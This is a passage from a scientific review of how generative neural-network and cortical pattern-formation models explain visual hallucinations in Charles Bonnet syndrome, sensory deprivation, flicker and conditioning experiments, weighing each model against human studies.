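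This last result reproduces a clinical finding from 2003, when Merabet and colleagues treated a patient whose hallucinations had followed damage to early visual areas. They stimulated those areas with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head induces currents in the cortex. The stimulation was of a kind thought to suppress activity, and the hallucinations stopped for a while. Reichert and colleagues present the case as a problem for the older "release" theory, which holds that signals from lower areas normally inhibit the images in higher areas. Under that theory, suppressing the early areas further should have made the hallucinations worse.

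Reichert and colleagues think the early and higher areas influence each other, because the model's first hidden layer decodes to something like the hallucinated object, which it cannot form without feedback from above. That layer may then help stabilize the whole pattern. A simpler explanation is that the early areas only supply the higher ones with unspecific activity, which suppression would cut off. Reichert and colleagues point out that in the same patient, stimulation that normally causes flashes of light also disrupted the hallucinations, which suggests that interference is enough without suppression. They did not simulate this second kind of stimulation, however, and both observations come from one person.

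### Brain activity before a hallucination

In *How do the blind ‘see’?*, Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020) studied how a hallucination starts. The simulations do not show this, because each trial restarts the network and the quality score covers only its state at the end. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They recruited five blind or severely sight-impaired people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, three of whom could report their hallucinations as they happened. One saw a continuous stream of still pictures, another saw an unfamiliar man's face that drifted and turned, and the third saw distorted black-and-white faces, rotating objects, patterns and flashes. They lay in the scanner with their eyes closed and spoke or pressed a button when an image appeared.

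The team then made films that imitated these hallucinations and showed them to 13 sighted people. For further comparison, all the participants, including 11 blind people without hallucinations, imagined faces, houses, objects and patterns on cue.

Hallucinations activated the whole visual hierarchy, and the pattern across the back of the brain correlated modestly with that of the sighted viewers (a median of 0.2). In the early and intermediate areas V1 to V4, activity began to build up on average 2.33 scans (complete images of the brain) before the reported onset of a hallucination, whereas in sighted people watching the films, the response fitted best at 0.26 scans before the picture appeared, which is close to simultaneous. Cued imagery showed no early build-up in either group. The early rise was weaker in higher areas, and activity tended to begin later the higher an area was in the hierarchy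 (r = 0.58). In the fusiform face area, it began about one scan before the report.

Hahamy and colleagues conclude that spontaneous fluctuations in early visual cortex accumulate until they cross a threshold and set off a cascade through the higher areas. They give two reasons to doubt that slow reporting explains the result. The participants said they could report hallucinations as promptly as they had once reported things they saw. More convincingly, a reporting delay should have shifted the timing of activity in all the visual areas by the same amount, and it did not. However, the central finding comes from only three participants.

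These findings partly support the Charles Bonnet model, since deprived cortex produces activity by itself, the activity spreads through the hierarchy, and early areas are involved from the beginning. They also offer another explanation for the 2003 case, because suppressing the area where the build-up begins should prevent the hallucination. But Hahamy and colleagues describe a process that starts in early areas and moves up, while the model's lower layers cannot produce an object without the top one. The two accounts are compatible if random activity in early areas triggers an episode and feedback from higher areas gives it a definite form. The fMRI data do not test that second step, because blood-oxygen levels change too slowly to show signals passing back and forth between areas.

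A build-up in V1 cannot be the only way a hallucination starts, because people with damage to early visual cortex can hallucinate too. The model supports the same conclusion, since it still hallucinates when its first hidden layer is silenced from the outset. All five of Hahamy's participants had eye disease and presumably a largely intact V1, so their hallucinations may start differently from those of stroke patients.

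Reichert and colleagues also predicted that if hallucinations come in episodes with quiet periods between them, activity during an episode should be higher than in normal vision, to keep the long-term average at the right level. Hahamy and colleagues did not test this prediction. They chose not to compare the strength of activation between hallucinations and films because they could not match the films closely enough to what the patients saw.

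### Is the visual cortex more excitable?

The model requires the visual cortex to become more excitable after sight loss, and there is good evidence that this happens in animals. ffytche describes experiments in which retinal damage reduced activity in some parts of visual cortex but caused lasting increases elsewhere, through weaker inhibition and stronger excitation between neurons. This mechanism differs from a change of bias, though its effect on firing could be similar.

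daSilva Morgan and colleagues tested the idea in people. They compared their 19 participants with Charles Bonnet syndrome with 18 people of similar age and visual acuity who had eye disease but had never hallucinated. This is a more useful comparison than one with sighted people, because sight loss alone can change the cortex. In the most direct test, they stimulated the back of the head with TMS and looked for the lowest intensity at which participants saw a flash of light. A more excitable cortex should need less stimulation. The median threshold was 73 per cent of the machine's maximum output in the hallucinating group and 78 per cent in the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within the hallucinating group, however, people with lower thresholds tended to have more severe hallucinations.

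The other measures were more favourable to the model but less direct. When participants moved their eyes across a chequerboard in the scanner, activity in early visual areas rose less in the hallucinating group than in the controls. The alpha rhythm, a brain wave that normally strengthens when people close their eyes, also changed less in the hallucinating group. The team interprets both results as signs that the cortex is already active at rest and so can respond less. The differences came mostly from people with complex hallucinations, which is encouraging for a model of complex hallucinations, but that subgroup had only ten members.

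A weaker response to a chequerboard could also mean that these participants saw it less well. The researchers matched the groups on acuity with both eyes open, which mainly reflects the better eye, and did not measure peripheral vision, which the task was designed to stimulate. The hallucinating group also reported less independence in daily life, which may indicate worse sight. daSilva Morgan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but conclude that the evidence overall favours raised excitability. Their TMS result makes a more cautious interpretation reasonable.

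The TMS result does not refute the model, though. The visual cortex should become more excitable in everyone who has lost the same amount of vision, whether or not they hallucinate, and in the simulations only a small further shift in bias separates a silent network from a hallucinating one. A difference that small could be undetectable with TMS, which also makes the model difficult to test by comparing groups. Repeated measurements in the same people, from before their first hallucination until after it, would be far more informative.

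Treatment is another possible test of the model. Most of the same patients later took part in a trial of brain stimulation intended to inhibit primary visual cortex, and those whose brain waves had suggested higher excitability were more likely to report fewer hallucinations afterwards. This agrees with the temporary-silencing simulation. However, longer suppression would lead the homeostatic rule to make the units even more excitable. Reichert and colleagues propose the opposite approach of raising activity in deprived areas, using drugs or stimulation too unspecific to form an image, so that the neurons reach their target activity without hallucinations.

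### Limits of the model and the problem of the minority

In 2013, Reichert and colleagues defended their use of simple training images because no good generative model of realistic images existed yet and a simple model was enough to demonstrate the mechanism. Networks can now generate photorealistic scenes, so the first reason no longer holds, but the second is still fair. Their network also has no separate areas for colour or movement. Reichert and colleagues expect that if it did, losing colour or movement input would produce hallucinations of the same kind, by analogy with the result of blanking half of the visual field.

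The symmetric connections are a more serious simplification, because the pathways running up the cortical hierarchy differ from those running down it. Reichert and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter unless some feature of the syndrome depends on the difference. The build-up that Hahamy and colleagues observed, which is strongest in early areas and weaker further up, could be such a feature.

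The comparisons with patients are also all qualitative. For example, both the network and patients show a delay between losing input and hallucinating. Reichert and colleagues say they aimed only for a qualitative match, because they had little beyond case reports to fit the model to. But a model with many adjustable parts can achieve such a match fairly easily, and the match would be stronger evidence if someone had tested the model's novel predictions, especially the one about the size of the blind area.

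The model does least well at explaining why most people who lose their sight do not have complex hallucinations. In the basic simulations, a trained network with blank input starts to hallucinate if it adapts for long enough, but only about 15 per cent of visually impaired people have complex hallucinations. Recent figures for the syndrome as a whole are a little higher but not very consistent. *The Relationship Between Physical Activity, Sleep, and Hallucinations in Adults* (2026) gives about one in six people with vision impairment, and *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (2026) gives about 20 per cent of those with moderate to severe impairment, yet both arrive at 47.2 million people worldwide. The true figure may be higher because, as *It Is All One-Sided* (2025) notes, some patients hide their hallucinations, fearing that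 doctors will think they are mentally ill. Even so, most visually impaired people would have to be hiding hallucinations for the figures to match the model.

Reichert and colleagues reply that people probably differ in factors that affect how much adaptation a network needs before it hallucinates, such as the kind of visual damage (a little random noise in the input brings hallucinations on sooner than a blank image does) and levels of the brain chemical acetylcholine. There may also be a limit to how excitable a neuron can become, so that in many people the cortex never reaches the point at which images appear. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on quantities that nobody has measured in patients. It also has to account for hallucinations in people who have lost less input. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome associated with unilateral vision loss* (2025) lists nine published patients who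 had lost vision in only one eye. Because the healthy eye still covers most of the visual field, their cortex had lost much less input than the blank-image simulation assumes.

People with cataracts could help test the model, because surgery restores their visual input. When input returns, the units in the model should fire above their targets, their biases should fall, and the hallucinations should disappear. In *Charles Bonnet syndrome in patients referred for cataract surgery*, Nielsen, Bjerager and colleagues (2026) screened 391 such patients for complex hallucinations, but their study was cross-sectional and designed to measure how common the syndrome is in this group. A test of the model would need to follow patients through surgery and measure the excitability of their visual cortex before and after.

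## Hallucinations under sensory deprivation and flicker

Healthy people can also hallucinate, often within a day or two when blindfolded and within minutes when looking at a featureless field or a flickering screen. These conditions are useful for testing the network models because experimenters control what reaches the eyes. People also see many geometric patterns under these conditions, and the main explanation for those patterns does not require top-down feedback.

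### Days under a blindfold

Merabet, Maguire and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, blindfolded 13 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 for 96 hours. Photographic paper inside each blindfold would have revealed any peeking. The participants carried tape recorders and described whatever they noticed, without knowing why the researchers wanted the recordings. Ten of the 13 reported visual hallucinations, while none of the 18 people in the same project who weren't blindfolded did.

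The hallucinations generally began between the first and second day, but three people had their first one within a few hours and two at about 12 hours. One woman saw only flashing lights, on the fourth day. Three people had only complex hallucinations, and six had both simple and complex ones. In two of those six, simple hallucinations developed into complex ones as the days passed.

Most of these times are compatible with homeostatic plasticity, which takes hours to days. Longer deprivation also seems to cause more hallucinations. In an older hospital study that Merabet and colleagues cite, all ten patients who wore eye patches for several weeks hallucinated, compared with 30 per cent of the 88 who wore them for 24 hours. However, that study did not control for medication or psychiatric illness. *Graphical illustration and functional neuroimaging of visual hallucinations during prolonged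 blindfolding* (Sireteanu, Oertel and colleagues, 2008) describes a healthy 37-year-old woman who hallucinated during three weeks of blindfolding.

The later course of the hallucinations fits the Charles Bonnet model less well. According to *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, most people's hallucinations during five days of blindfolding coincided with a peak in visual cortex excitability on the first two days, then generally subsided. The model requires this peak, but its homeostatic rule would keep excitability high for as long as the input is missing, and the hallucinations subsided while the blindfolds were still on. Reichert and colleagues attribute the similar decline in patients to slow relearning, which would have to happen within days to explain this result.

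The model also leaves out the influence of context. One woman knew she was standing in front of a mirror when she saw a green face with big eyes. Another picked up a water pitcher and felt that she could see it as she poured. Merabet and colleagues suggest that feedback from other brain areas organises random activity in the visual cortex into something that suits the situation. The DBM has no input from touch or from knowledge of the surroundings, so it could not favour a pitcher over a peacock feather. Seeing the pitcher may have been closer to mental imagery than to hallucination, since the woman was holding a real one.

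### Minutes in a Ganzfeld or in front of a flickering screen

Shenyan and colleagues compared the Ganzfeld with Ganzflicker, in which a person watches a screen alternate between two plain colours, in this case black and red at 10 Hz (ten cycles a second). Thirty people with an average age of 29.5 tried both methods, some starting with one and some with the other. They pressed one key when a hallucination appeared and another when it had faded, briefly described it, and later drew it. The researchers used the descriptions and drawings to classify each hallucination as simple or complex.

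| | Ganzflicker | Ganzfeld |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Most common starting time, simple hallucinations | 94 seconds | 269 seconds |
| Most common starting time, complex hallucinations | 266 seconds | 828 seconds |
| Simple hallucinations for each complex one | 11.5 | 4 |

Simple hallucinations were 5.75 times as frequent under flicker as in the Ganzfeld, but the rates of complex ones did not differ reliably. As a result, about one in five hallucinations was complex in the Ganzfeld, compared with about one in 12 under flicker. Participants' answers to two questionnaires afterwards showed the same pattern. Shenyan and colleagues conclude that visual stimulation is the main cause of simple hallucinations and that complex ones depend more on top-down processes.

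The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The study's fitted rates imply that complex hallucinations were about 1.6 times as frequent under flicker, and with 30 participants a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Even equal rates would show only that flicker does not drive complex hallucinations, not that feedback does. The researchers had also told participants that they might see faces, animals or scenes, and acknowledge that suggestion could have contributed.

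People who hallucinated often with one method tended to do so with the other (a rank correlation of 0.55), which suggests a shared cause, such as a more excitable visual cortex. A similar correlation could also arise because people differ in how clear an image has to be before they press a key. One of the two questionnaires supported the link between the methods, but the other showed only a weak correlation that could be due to chance.

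Under flicker, people described tunnels, spirals and grids, whereas in the Ganzfeld they described swirls, bubbles and clouds, with hardly any regular geometry. The Ganzfeld images also lasted longer.

In a much larger study in 2022, 6,664 volunteers watched red and black flicker at 7.5 Hz at home for about ten minutes. Most had found the study through a popular science article. The volunteers rated the vividness of their mental imagery from 0 to 10 and described what they had seen. Chkhaidze, Reeder and colleagues (2025), in *From dots to faces*, analysed the 4,365 usable descriptions in English. A program grouped more than 10,000 sentences with similar meanings into 28 topics, ranging from dots, lines and flashes to faces, forests and hallways. Simple geometric content was among the most common.

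People with stronger imagery wrote more about faces, hallways, skylines and forests, while people with weaker imagery wrote more about movement, flashes and lines. Chkhaidze and colleagues propose that everyone's early visual cortex represents simple features similarly, but that people with weak imagery have weaker connections from higher areas and so combine those features into objects less often. The findings are consistent with a role for feedback in complex hallucinations, but the topics explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in imagery ratings, and the study included no brain measurements.

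The topic labels are also rough. The paper's example of the "city skyline" topic compares the experience to looking at a bright light with closed eyes. It is also unclear how much the questionnaire influenced the descriptions. According to an earlier conference paper by Chkhaidze, Kiyonaga and colleagues, *Visual Imagery Vividness Predicts the Complexity of Induced Hallucinations*, participants chose from a list that included "animals, faces, buildings" before writing their descriptions, but according to the later paper, they wrote the descriptions first.

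Complex hallucinations also occur when people face a strobe light with their eyes closed. Beauté, Schwartzman and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)*, analysed 326 short reports from visitors to the Dreamachine, an installation that combines a strobe with surround sound. Most such studies use closed questionnaires, but these visitors completed the phrase "In Dreamachine I experienced...". Their reports included both geometric patterns and complex hallucinations. Chkhaidze and colleagues cite a study in which some people saw fish, sharks and ocean scenes that seemed to depend on the colour of the light and the background sound, though only about a fifth of the participants were susceptible to this.

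### Noise and a single unchanging image in the Boltzmann machine

Reichert and colleagues ran two further simulations of their Charles Bonnet network, using input that resembles these conditions more closely than blank input does. In the first, they switched on a random 10 per cent of the pixels in every image. Hallucinations began after fewer iterations than with blank input, and with less change in the units' excitability. Random pixels contain no shapes, but they provide some input to the hidden units, so the biases do not have to rise as far before the learned patterns appear.

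The team thinks this might explain why hallucinations seem to stop in some patients once they lose their sight completely. Neurons that are already as excitable as they can be may need some remaining input, even if only noise, before images can form.

In the second simulation, the researchers clamped the pixels to one training image throughout the adaptation. At first, the images they decoded from the hidden layers matched the input. Over time, the decoded images changed to show other objects, although the real image was still in the visible layer. Some of the hallucinated shapes shared no parts with the real one. The connections had not changed, and when they modestly strengthened the signals from below, the hidden layers represented the real image again.

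A simplified example shows how the homeostatic rule causes this. Suppose that one unit fires only for a 7, and that a tenth of the training images are sevens. The unit's target is then 0.1. If the input is always a 3, the unit stays silent, and with the adaptation rate of 0.04 that the team used for digits, its bias rises by 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 per iteration. A unit that fires only for a 3 also has a target of 0.1, but it now fires constantly, so its bias falls by 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. The representation of the real image therefore weakens nine times as fast as the others strengthen. The contrast is less extreme in the actual network, because each unit helps represent many digits. But the example explains why total activity in the simulation first dropped, then recovered as hallucinated objects replaced the real image.

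Total activity had been at or above its normal level before that drop, so a general shortage of activity can't have started the process. Reichert and colleagues conclude that even plentiful input can cause hallucinations if it fails to evoke a wide enough range of what the network has learned.

### Can a lack of variety cause hallucinations in people?

The human evidence for this claim is weak. A Ganzfeld supplies plenty of light, so hallucinations don't require a complete lack of input. But it removes both structure and variety, so we can't tell which of the two matters. Ganzflicker supplies even stronger input with almost no variety, and people readily hallucinate while watching it. However, most of what they see is geometric, and the DBM is meant to explain hallucinations of objects.

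The simulation's timescale also doesn't match the experiment's. Reichert and colleagues state that their fixed-image simulation represents slow changes over perhaps days or longer, not the quick adaptation that occurs while someone looks at a scene. In Shenyan and colleagues' experiment, hallucinations were common within five minutes. A faster process might have a similar effect, since Merabet and colleagues cite evidence that the visual cortex becomes more excitable within minutes of losing all light. But that mechanism would differ from the simulated one, and the evidence concerns darkness rather than monotony.

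In a direct test, volunteers would look at one ordinary, detailed scene for days and record whether they begin to see other things in its place. Even then, their eyes would keep moving, so the input to any one part of early visual cortex would vary far more than it does in the simulation. Reichert and colleagues note that there has been little experimental work on impoverished input since the 1960s. They also make the more practical prediction that people with a less extensive loss, such as loss of colour vision only, should have less varied hallucinations.

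### Geometric patterns without feedback

The leading theory of geometric hallucinations depends on lateral connections within a layer, which a standard DBM lacks, and has no higher layers. Bard Ermentrout and Jack Cowan proposed it in 1979 to explain the patterns people see in the early stages of drug-induced hallucinations. *A Model for the Origin and Properties of Flicker-Induced Geometric Phosphenes* (Rule, Stoffregen and Ermentrout, 2011) summarises the theory and extends it to flicker. Phosphenes are sensations of light without a matching visual stimulus.

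In the theory, excitation spreads over short distances in primary visual cortex and inhibition spreads further. If activity rises slightly at one point, excitation strengthens the rise, while inhibition lowers activity in the surrounding cortex. The suppressed cells then send out less inhibition, so activity can rise again on their far side. Bands of high and low activity can therefore form even though the input has no bands.

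Ermentrout and Cowan treated excitatory and inhibitory cells as separate populations, but a simplified equation with one population shows the same effect:

∂a(x, t)/∂t = −a(x, t) + ∫ w(x − x′) f(a(x′, t)) dx′ + h

Here *a*(*x*, *t*) is the activity at position *x* in the cortex at time *t*, measured in units of the time activity takes to fade. The function *w* gives the effect of one position on another, which is positive at short distances and negative at longer ones. The S-shaped function *f* converts activity into a firing rate, and *h* is a constant input. The integral adds up the effects of all positions *x*′.

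One solution of the equation is the same level of activity everywhere. To find out whether this uniform state is stable, one adds a tiny ripple, cos(kx), and checks whether it grows. A larger *k* means more closely spaced bands. The ripple grows or shrinks at the rate

λ(k) = −1 + g × ŵ(k), where ŵ(k) = ∫ w(x) cos(kx) dx

The number g is the slope of f at the uniform state, so it measures how strongly cells respond to a small change. ŵ(k) measures how much the connections reinforce bands with that spacing. A pattern emerges from uniform activity if

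g × ŵ(k) > 1 for some k other than 0, while g × ŵ(0) < 1

The second condition rules out the case in which activity simply rises everywhere.

For example, let excitation and inhibition follow bell curves, each with a total strength of 2, and let inhibition spread twice as far as excitation. They cancel out for uniform changes, so ŵ(0) = 0. The connections most strongly reinforce bands spaced about 6.5 times the standard deviation of the excitatory curve, where ŵ = 0.945. If g is 1, the ripple's growth rate is −0.055 and it fades. If g is 1.1, the rate is about +0.04 and the ripple grows until the S-shape of f limits it.

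In this example, a 10 per cent increase in excitability is enough to turn uniform activity into stripes. A drug might cause such an increase, and so might the homeostatic adjustment that follows sight loss. The latter could help explain why simple hallucinations are more common than complex ones in Charles Bonnet syndrome.

On a flat sheet of cortex, ripples in every direction grow equally fast at first. A ripple in a single direction produces stripes, and several together can produce a grid of squares or hexagons. People don't see these patterns as they are laid out on the cortex, because the cortical map of the visual field is distorted and gives far more space to the centre of gaze than to the edges. Away from the very centre, the map is roughly a logarithm. If a point in the visual field is at distance *r* from the centre of gaze and at angle θ around it, its position on the cortex is

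(x, y) = (ln r, θ)

Each vertical stripe on the cortex has a constant x, so it corresponds to a circle around the centre of gaze. Evenly spaced stripes at x = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 correspond to circles with radii of 1, 1.6, 2.7 and 4.5. The gaps between the circles widen towards the edge, like the gaps between the rings of a tunnel seen from inside. Horizontal stripes correspond to rays that spread from the centre. Diagonal stripes correspond to spirals, because the angle changes steadily with ln r along each stripe. Hexagonal patterns become honeycombs with larger cells towards the edge.

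In 2001, Paul Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues extended the theory by including the preference of cells in primary visual cortex for edges of a particular orientation. The theory can then produce patterns made of fine lines, such as cobwebs, as well as patches of light and dark. It accounts for all four of Klüver's shapes without learning, stored images or signals from higher areas.

### How flicker could produce the patterns

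In the flicker model of Rule and colleagues, activity stays uniform until the light begins to flash. When disturbed, the activity returns to its resting level through an oscillation of about 13 Hz that dies away. Flashes at certain rates reinforce this oscillation, so patterns form only within particular frequency ranges.

Flashes at about 17 to 25 Hz produce stripes in the model, which people would see as tunnels, rays or spirals. The active and quiet stripes change places after each flash, so the pattern repeats every second flash. Flashes at about 8 to 12 Hz mostly produce hexagonal arrays of spots that repeat every flash. Rule and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry. Stripes and the gaps between them have the same shape, so they can swap places exactly, but separate spots cannot swap places with the connected background around them.

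Some human reports agree with this. In an experiment that Rule and colleagues cite, people mostly described spirals, waves, rays and lines at 20 to 30 Hz, and zigzags, honeycombs and rectangles at 10 Hz, although most types of pattern appeared over a broad range of frequencies. The Ganzflicker results agree less well, because the model associates tunnels and spirals with faster flicker, but Shenyan and colleagues' participants saw them at 10 Hz and many people watching at home saw them at 7.5 Hz. The model also predicts coarser patterns as the frequency rises within each range, whereas an older study, which nobody has replicated, found the opposite.

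The exact frequencies probably depend on details of the network. *Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population* describes another model of the cortex, in which patterns form between 8 and 18 Hz and repeat on every second flash. The two models therefore predict different rhythms for the pattern at 10 Hz, and brain recordings with enough spatial detail could show which is right. The same paper reports that people's hallucinations had the highest contrast at 11 Hz, within the range where both models form patterns.

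Findings from sensory deprivation give the lateral theory less support. Tunnels and grids were largely missing from the Ganzfeld reports, and most of the simple hallucinations under the blindfold were flashes or spots of light. Shenyan and colleagues suggest that without strong input the visual cortex may not be active enough to form regular patterns. That is plausible, but neither kind of model explains the swirls and clouds of the Ganzfeld in detail.

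### From geometry to objects

The lateral theory explains the regular patterns people see under flicker and drugs well, but it can't produce a face or a marble building, because its connections depend only on distance and orientation and contain no information about what such objects look like. The DBM can produce objects it has learned, but it has no lateral connections and its training images contained no spirals or honeycombs, so it doesn't explain why people who have taken different drugs or watched different lights all see the same few shapes.

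Some people seem to progress from simple to complex hallucinations. Two of the blindfolded participants did so over several days, and in both of Shenyan and colleagues' conditions, complex hallucinations peaked several minutes after simple ones. One participant in the home study saw "a potato that turned into an old mans face". Researchers often suggest that early visual cortex supplies basic forms and higher areas then interpret them as objects, much as people see faces in clouds.

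No model described here simulates this progression. The DBM's hallucinations of digits became clearer as adaptation continued, but they began as blurred digits, whereas in this progression a lattice becomes a face. Adding lateral connections to the lower layers of a DBM could combine the two mechanisms. Patterns would then form in those layers first, and the higher layers might turn them into whichever learned object they most resembled. This idea is reasonable because even random input from below made hallucinations start sooner in the noise simulation.

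However, there are good reasons to doubt that hallucinated objects usually develop from geometric patterns. Three of the blindfolded participants had complex hallucinations without reporting any simple ones. The man whose images became most elaborate had seen lamps, trees and whole landscapes near the beginning, along with flashing lights. In the Ganzfeld, simple hallucinations had a second peak at 829 seconds, almost exactly when complex ones were most common, so one kind had not replaced the other. If objects developed from patterns, flicker should also have produced many more objects than the Ganzfeld did, because it produced nearly six times as many patterns. The increase in complex hallucinations was much smaller, if there was one at all. A simpler explanation for the timing is that the two kinds arise separately and the process behind complex hallucinations takes longer to start.

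## How the balance between input and feedback is set

Internally generated content can also dominate perception without any loss of input. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome hallucinate more when they are drowsy, although their eyes are no worse then, and people who take psychedelics usually have healthy eyes. Researchers therefore also model changes in how the brain weights sensory input against feedback, but they disagree about the direction of the change, especially for psychedelics.

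### Acetylcholine in the Boltzmann machine

Reichert and colleagues link the effect of drowsiness to acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that seems to favour sensory input over signals from within the cortex. Nothing suggests that people with Charles Bonnet syndrome have too little of it overall, so the team assumes that its level simply drops when they are drowsy, as it would in anyone. In the model, a number α between 0 and 1 stands for the acetylcholine level. It rescales the input to each hidden layer that has another layer above it:

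P(x_i = 1) = σ(2α × input from below + 2(1 − α) × input from above + bias)

When α is 0.5, both multipliers are 1 and the network behaves normally. When α is 0.3, the network multiplies input from below by 0.6 and input from above by 1.4. When α is 0.7, the multipliers swap. In the three-unit example network, if the pixel is off and the top unit is on, the middle unit fires 50 per cent of the time when α is 0.5, 69 per cent when it is 0.3 and 31 per cent when it is 0.7.

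In the 2010 simulation, the network adapted to blank input by the usual homeostatic rule with α at 0.5, and the researchers tested it at regular intervals with α at 0.3 to represent spells of drowsiness. When the biases had changed by 0.5 on average, the network did not yet hallucinate at the normal setting. At the drowsy setting, it produced images that were much clearer, on average, than those it would produce at the normal setting after adapting fully. With α at 0.7, it never hallucinated. A partly adapted network therefore hallucinates only when "drowsy", and the team uses this result to explain the pattern in patients.

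However, the simulation changes more than the balance between the two signals. Blank pixels send no signal, so weakening their input has no effect on the first hidden layer, while the feedback to that layer becomes 40 per cent stronger. The top layer still receives its full input from the layer below and returns a stronger signal, so the loop between the top two layers also becomes 40 per cent stronger. Increasing feedback alone might therefore have much the same effect.

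Changing α also gives each connection a different strength in each direction, so the network is no longer a true Boltzmann machine and its energy formula no longer predicts how often each state occurs. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that α is a heuristic. It resembles the mixing parameter in some networks trained with the wake-sleep algorithm, which alternates between perceiving data and generating it.

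The 2013 paper shows that acetylcholine also affects normal perception. When the researchers erased part of a shape or digit, the network's hidden layers filled in some of the missing outline, and the higher layers filled in more than the lower ones. Lower acetylcholine increased this completion and higher acetylcholine reduced it. Lower acetylcholine therefore helps the network complete a partly hidden object, but also makes it more likely to produce an object without input.

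The team then alternated low and high acetylcholine levels during adaptation, so that the average was normal. Hallucinations again began in the low-level trials. Later, activity in those trials was about twice as high as in the others, because the homeostatic rule matched only the average of the two. The hallucinated digits became exaggerated and less varied for a time. Reichert and colleagues tentatively compare this to the unnaturally brilliant colours some patients report, but the comparison is loose because the network was trained only on black-and-white images.

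Dreaming is harder to reconcile with this account. Acetylcholine levels in the cortex are higher during rapid eye movement sleep, when people are most likely to dream, than when they are awake. There is also evidence that high concentrations can allow feedback to drive some cortical cells. Acetylcholine may therefore have different effects in different states or cell types, which a single number can't represent.

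### Competition between seeing and imagining

Reichert and colleagues also suggested that mental imagery is less vivid than hallucination because it engages only the higher visual areas, while hallucination engages the whole hierarchy. A later model with five layers explains how ordinary sight could keep imagery out of the lower areas. The modellers fixed the bottom layer to a photograph of a camel, to represent what the eyes receive, and the top layer to a reduced photograph of a hat, to represent what the person is thinking about. Each layer in between repeatedly replaced its state with a weighted average of that state, the layer above and a blurred copy of the layer below, until the pattern settled.

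The averaging rule makes it possible to calculate how much each middle layer owes to the thought and how much to the eyes. For uniform images, the thought's share is as follows:

| Layer | Equal weights | Input weighted double | Feedback weighted double | Input disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 75% | 47% | 93% | 100% |
| Third | 50% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Second | 25% | 7% | 53% | 100% |

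The modellers assume that lower layers contribute the sensory detail of an experience and higher layers contribute its meaning. When a person sees, the external image dominates every layer. When a person imagines, the thought dominates the higher layers while input dominates the lower ones, so someone who thinks of a hat while looking at a camel still sees the camel. When a person hallucinates, the thought dominates the lower layers too, either because feedback has too much weight or because input is disconnected. The modellers also attribute differences in imagery between people to differences in this weighting, from those who picture nothing to those whose images are almost as vivid as sight.

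Among people with Parkinson's disease, imagining something tends to affect what they see next more strongly in those who hallucinate than in those who don't. Some people with damage to nearly all of their primary visual cortex can still form mental images, which suggests that imagery doesn't depend on the lowest cortical level.

The model is less convincing about loss of input. If disconnection were enough, people should hallucinate soon after closing their eyes. The modellers reply that closed eyes still provide an image of darkness, which competes with thoughts. But this requires an independent way to tell darkness from disconnection, which the model lacks. The Charles Bonnet model better explains the delay before hallucinations begin, because its units must first become more excitable.

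The competition model also does not explain where a hallucination's content comes from, because the modellers supply the picture of the hat and the network has learned nothing about hats. The picture loses detail as it travels down from the smaller top layer, but patients often describe hallucinations as sharper than their remaining sight. Feedback of this kind is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, and the modellers accept that spontaneous activity in early visual areas probably contributes.

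### Precision weighting

In both networks, the researchers choose the weights by hand. Predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly compares its predictions with its input, gives a reason for the weights: each signal should count in proportion to its reliability, or precision. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a signal that varies little around the true value has high precision. If both the expectation and the input follow bell curves, the best estimate is

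estimate = (π_e × expectation + π_s × input) / (π_e + π_s)

where π_e is the precision of the expectation and π_s that of the input.

Suppose someone expects a value of 10, with precision 1, and the sensory input is 4, with precision 4. The estimate is (10 + 16) / 5 = 5.2, fairly close to the input. If the precision of the input falls to 0.25, the estimate becomes (10 + 1) / 1.25 = 8.8. If it falls to zero, the estimate is the expected value, 10.

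Predictive coding reaches the same answers by correcting errors. The input is 6 below the prediction, and the system lowers its estimate by a fraction π_s / (π_e + π_s) of that error. This fraction is 0.8 in the first case, 0.2 in the second and zero in the third.

An overconfident expectation can have the same effect as unreliable input. If the input keeps its precision of 4 but the precision of the expectation rises from 1 to 16, the estimate is again 8.8. According to *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, a listener may hallucinate a voice either by being too confident that someone is speaking or by giving too little weight to the silence that contradicts this. The two cases differ in how confident the estimate is. Its precision is the sum of the two precisions, which is 1.25 when the input becomes unreliable and 20 when the expectation becomes overconfident. In this simple model,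 a hallucination that feels certain is therefore easier to explain by overconfidence than by loss of input.

This calculation explains why an estimate of one quantity, such as speed or loudness, shifts. Reichert and colleagues point out that such a model can account for some illusions, such as those that arise from expecting objects to move slowly, but doesn't produce a visual representation of the object. Producing a whole scene requires a learned generative model, which supplies the shapes and their arrangement. Precision could then determine how strongly that content competes with the input.

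The DBM has the generative model but no way to estimate precision, so Reichert and colleagues hesitate to describe their acetylcholine factor in Bayesian terms. In an earlier model by Angela Yu and Peter Dayan, acetylcholine represents uncertainty about the current expectation, and the system adjusts its level as evidence arrives. However, that model deals with a simple variable and combines expectation and input at only one stage.

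### Conditioned hallucinations

If overweighted expectations cause hallucinations, people who hallucinate should more readily hear a sound they have learned to expect. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tested this in 59 people. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness but did not hear voices, 15 heard voices daily but had no diagnosis, and 15 neither heard voices nor had a diagnosis.

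The participants listened for a faint tone in white noise while a chequerboard appeared. The researchers had first measured how loud the tone needed to be for each person to detect it. There were 12 blocks of 30 trials. In the early blocks, the chequerboard often came with a tone at this threshold, so that participants learned to associate the two. Later, fainter tones and trials with no tone became more common. If a participant reported a tone when there was none, the researchers counted the report as a conditioned hallucination. Participants held the response button down longer if they felt more confident.

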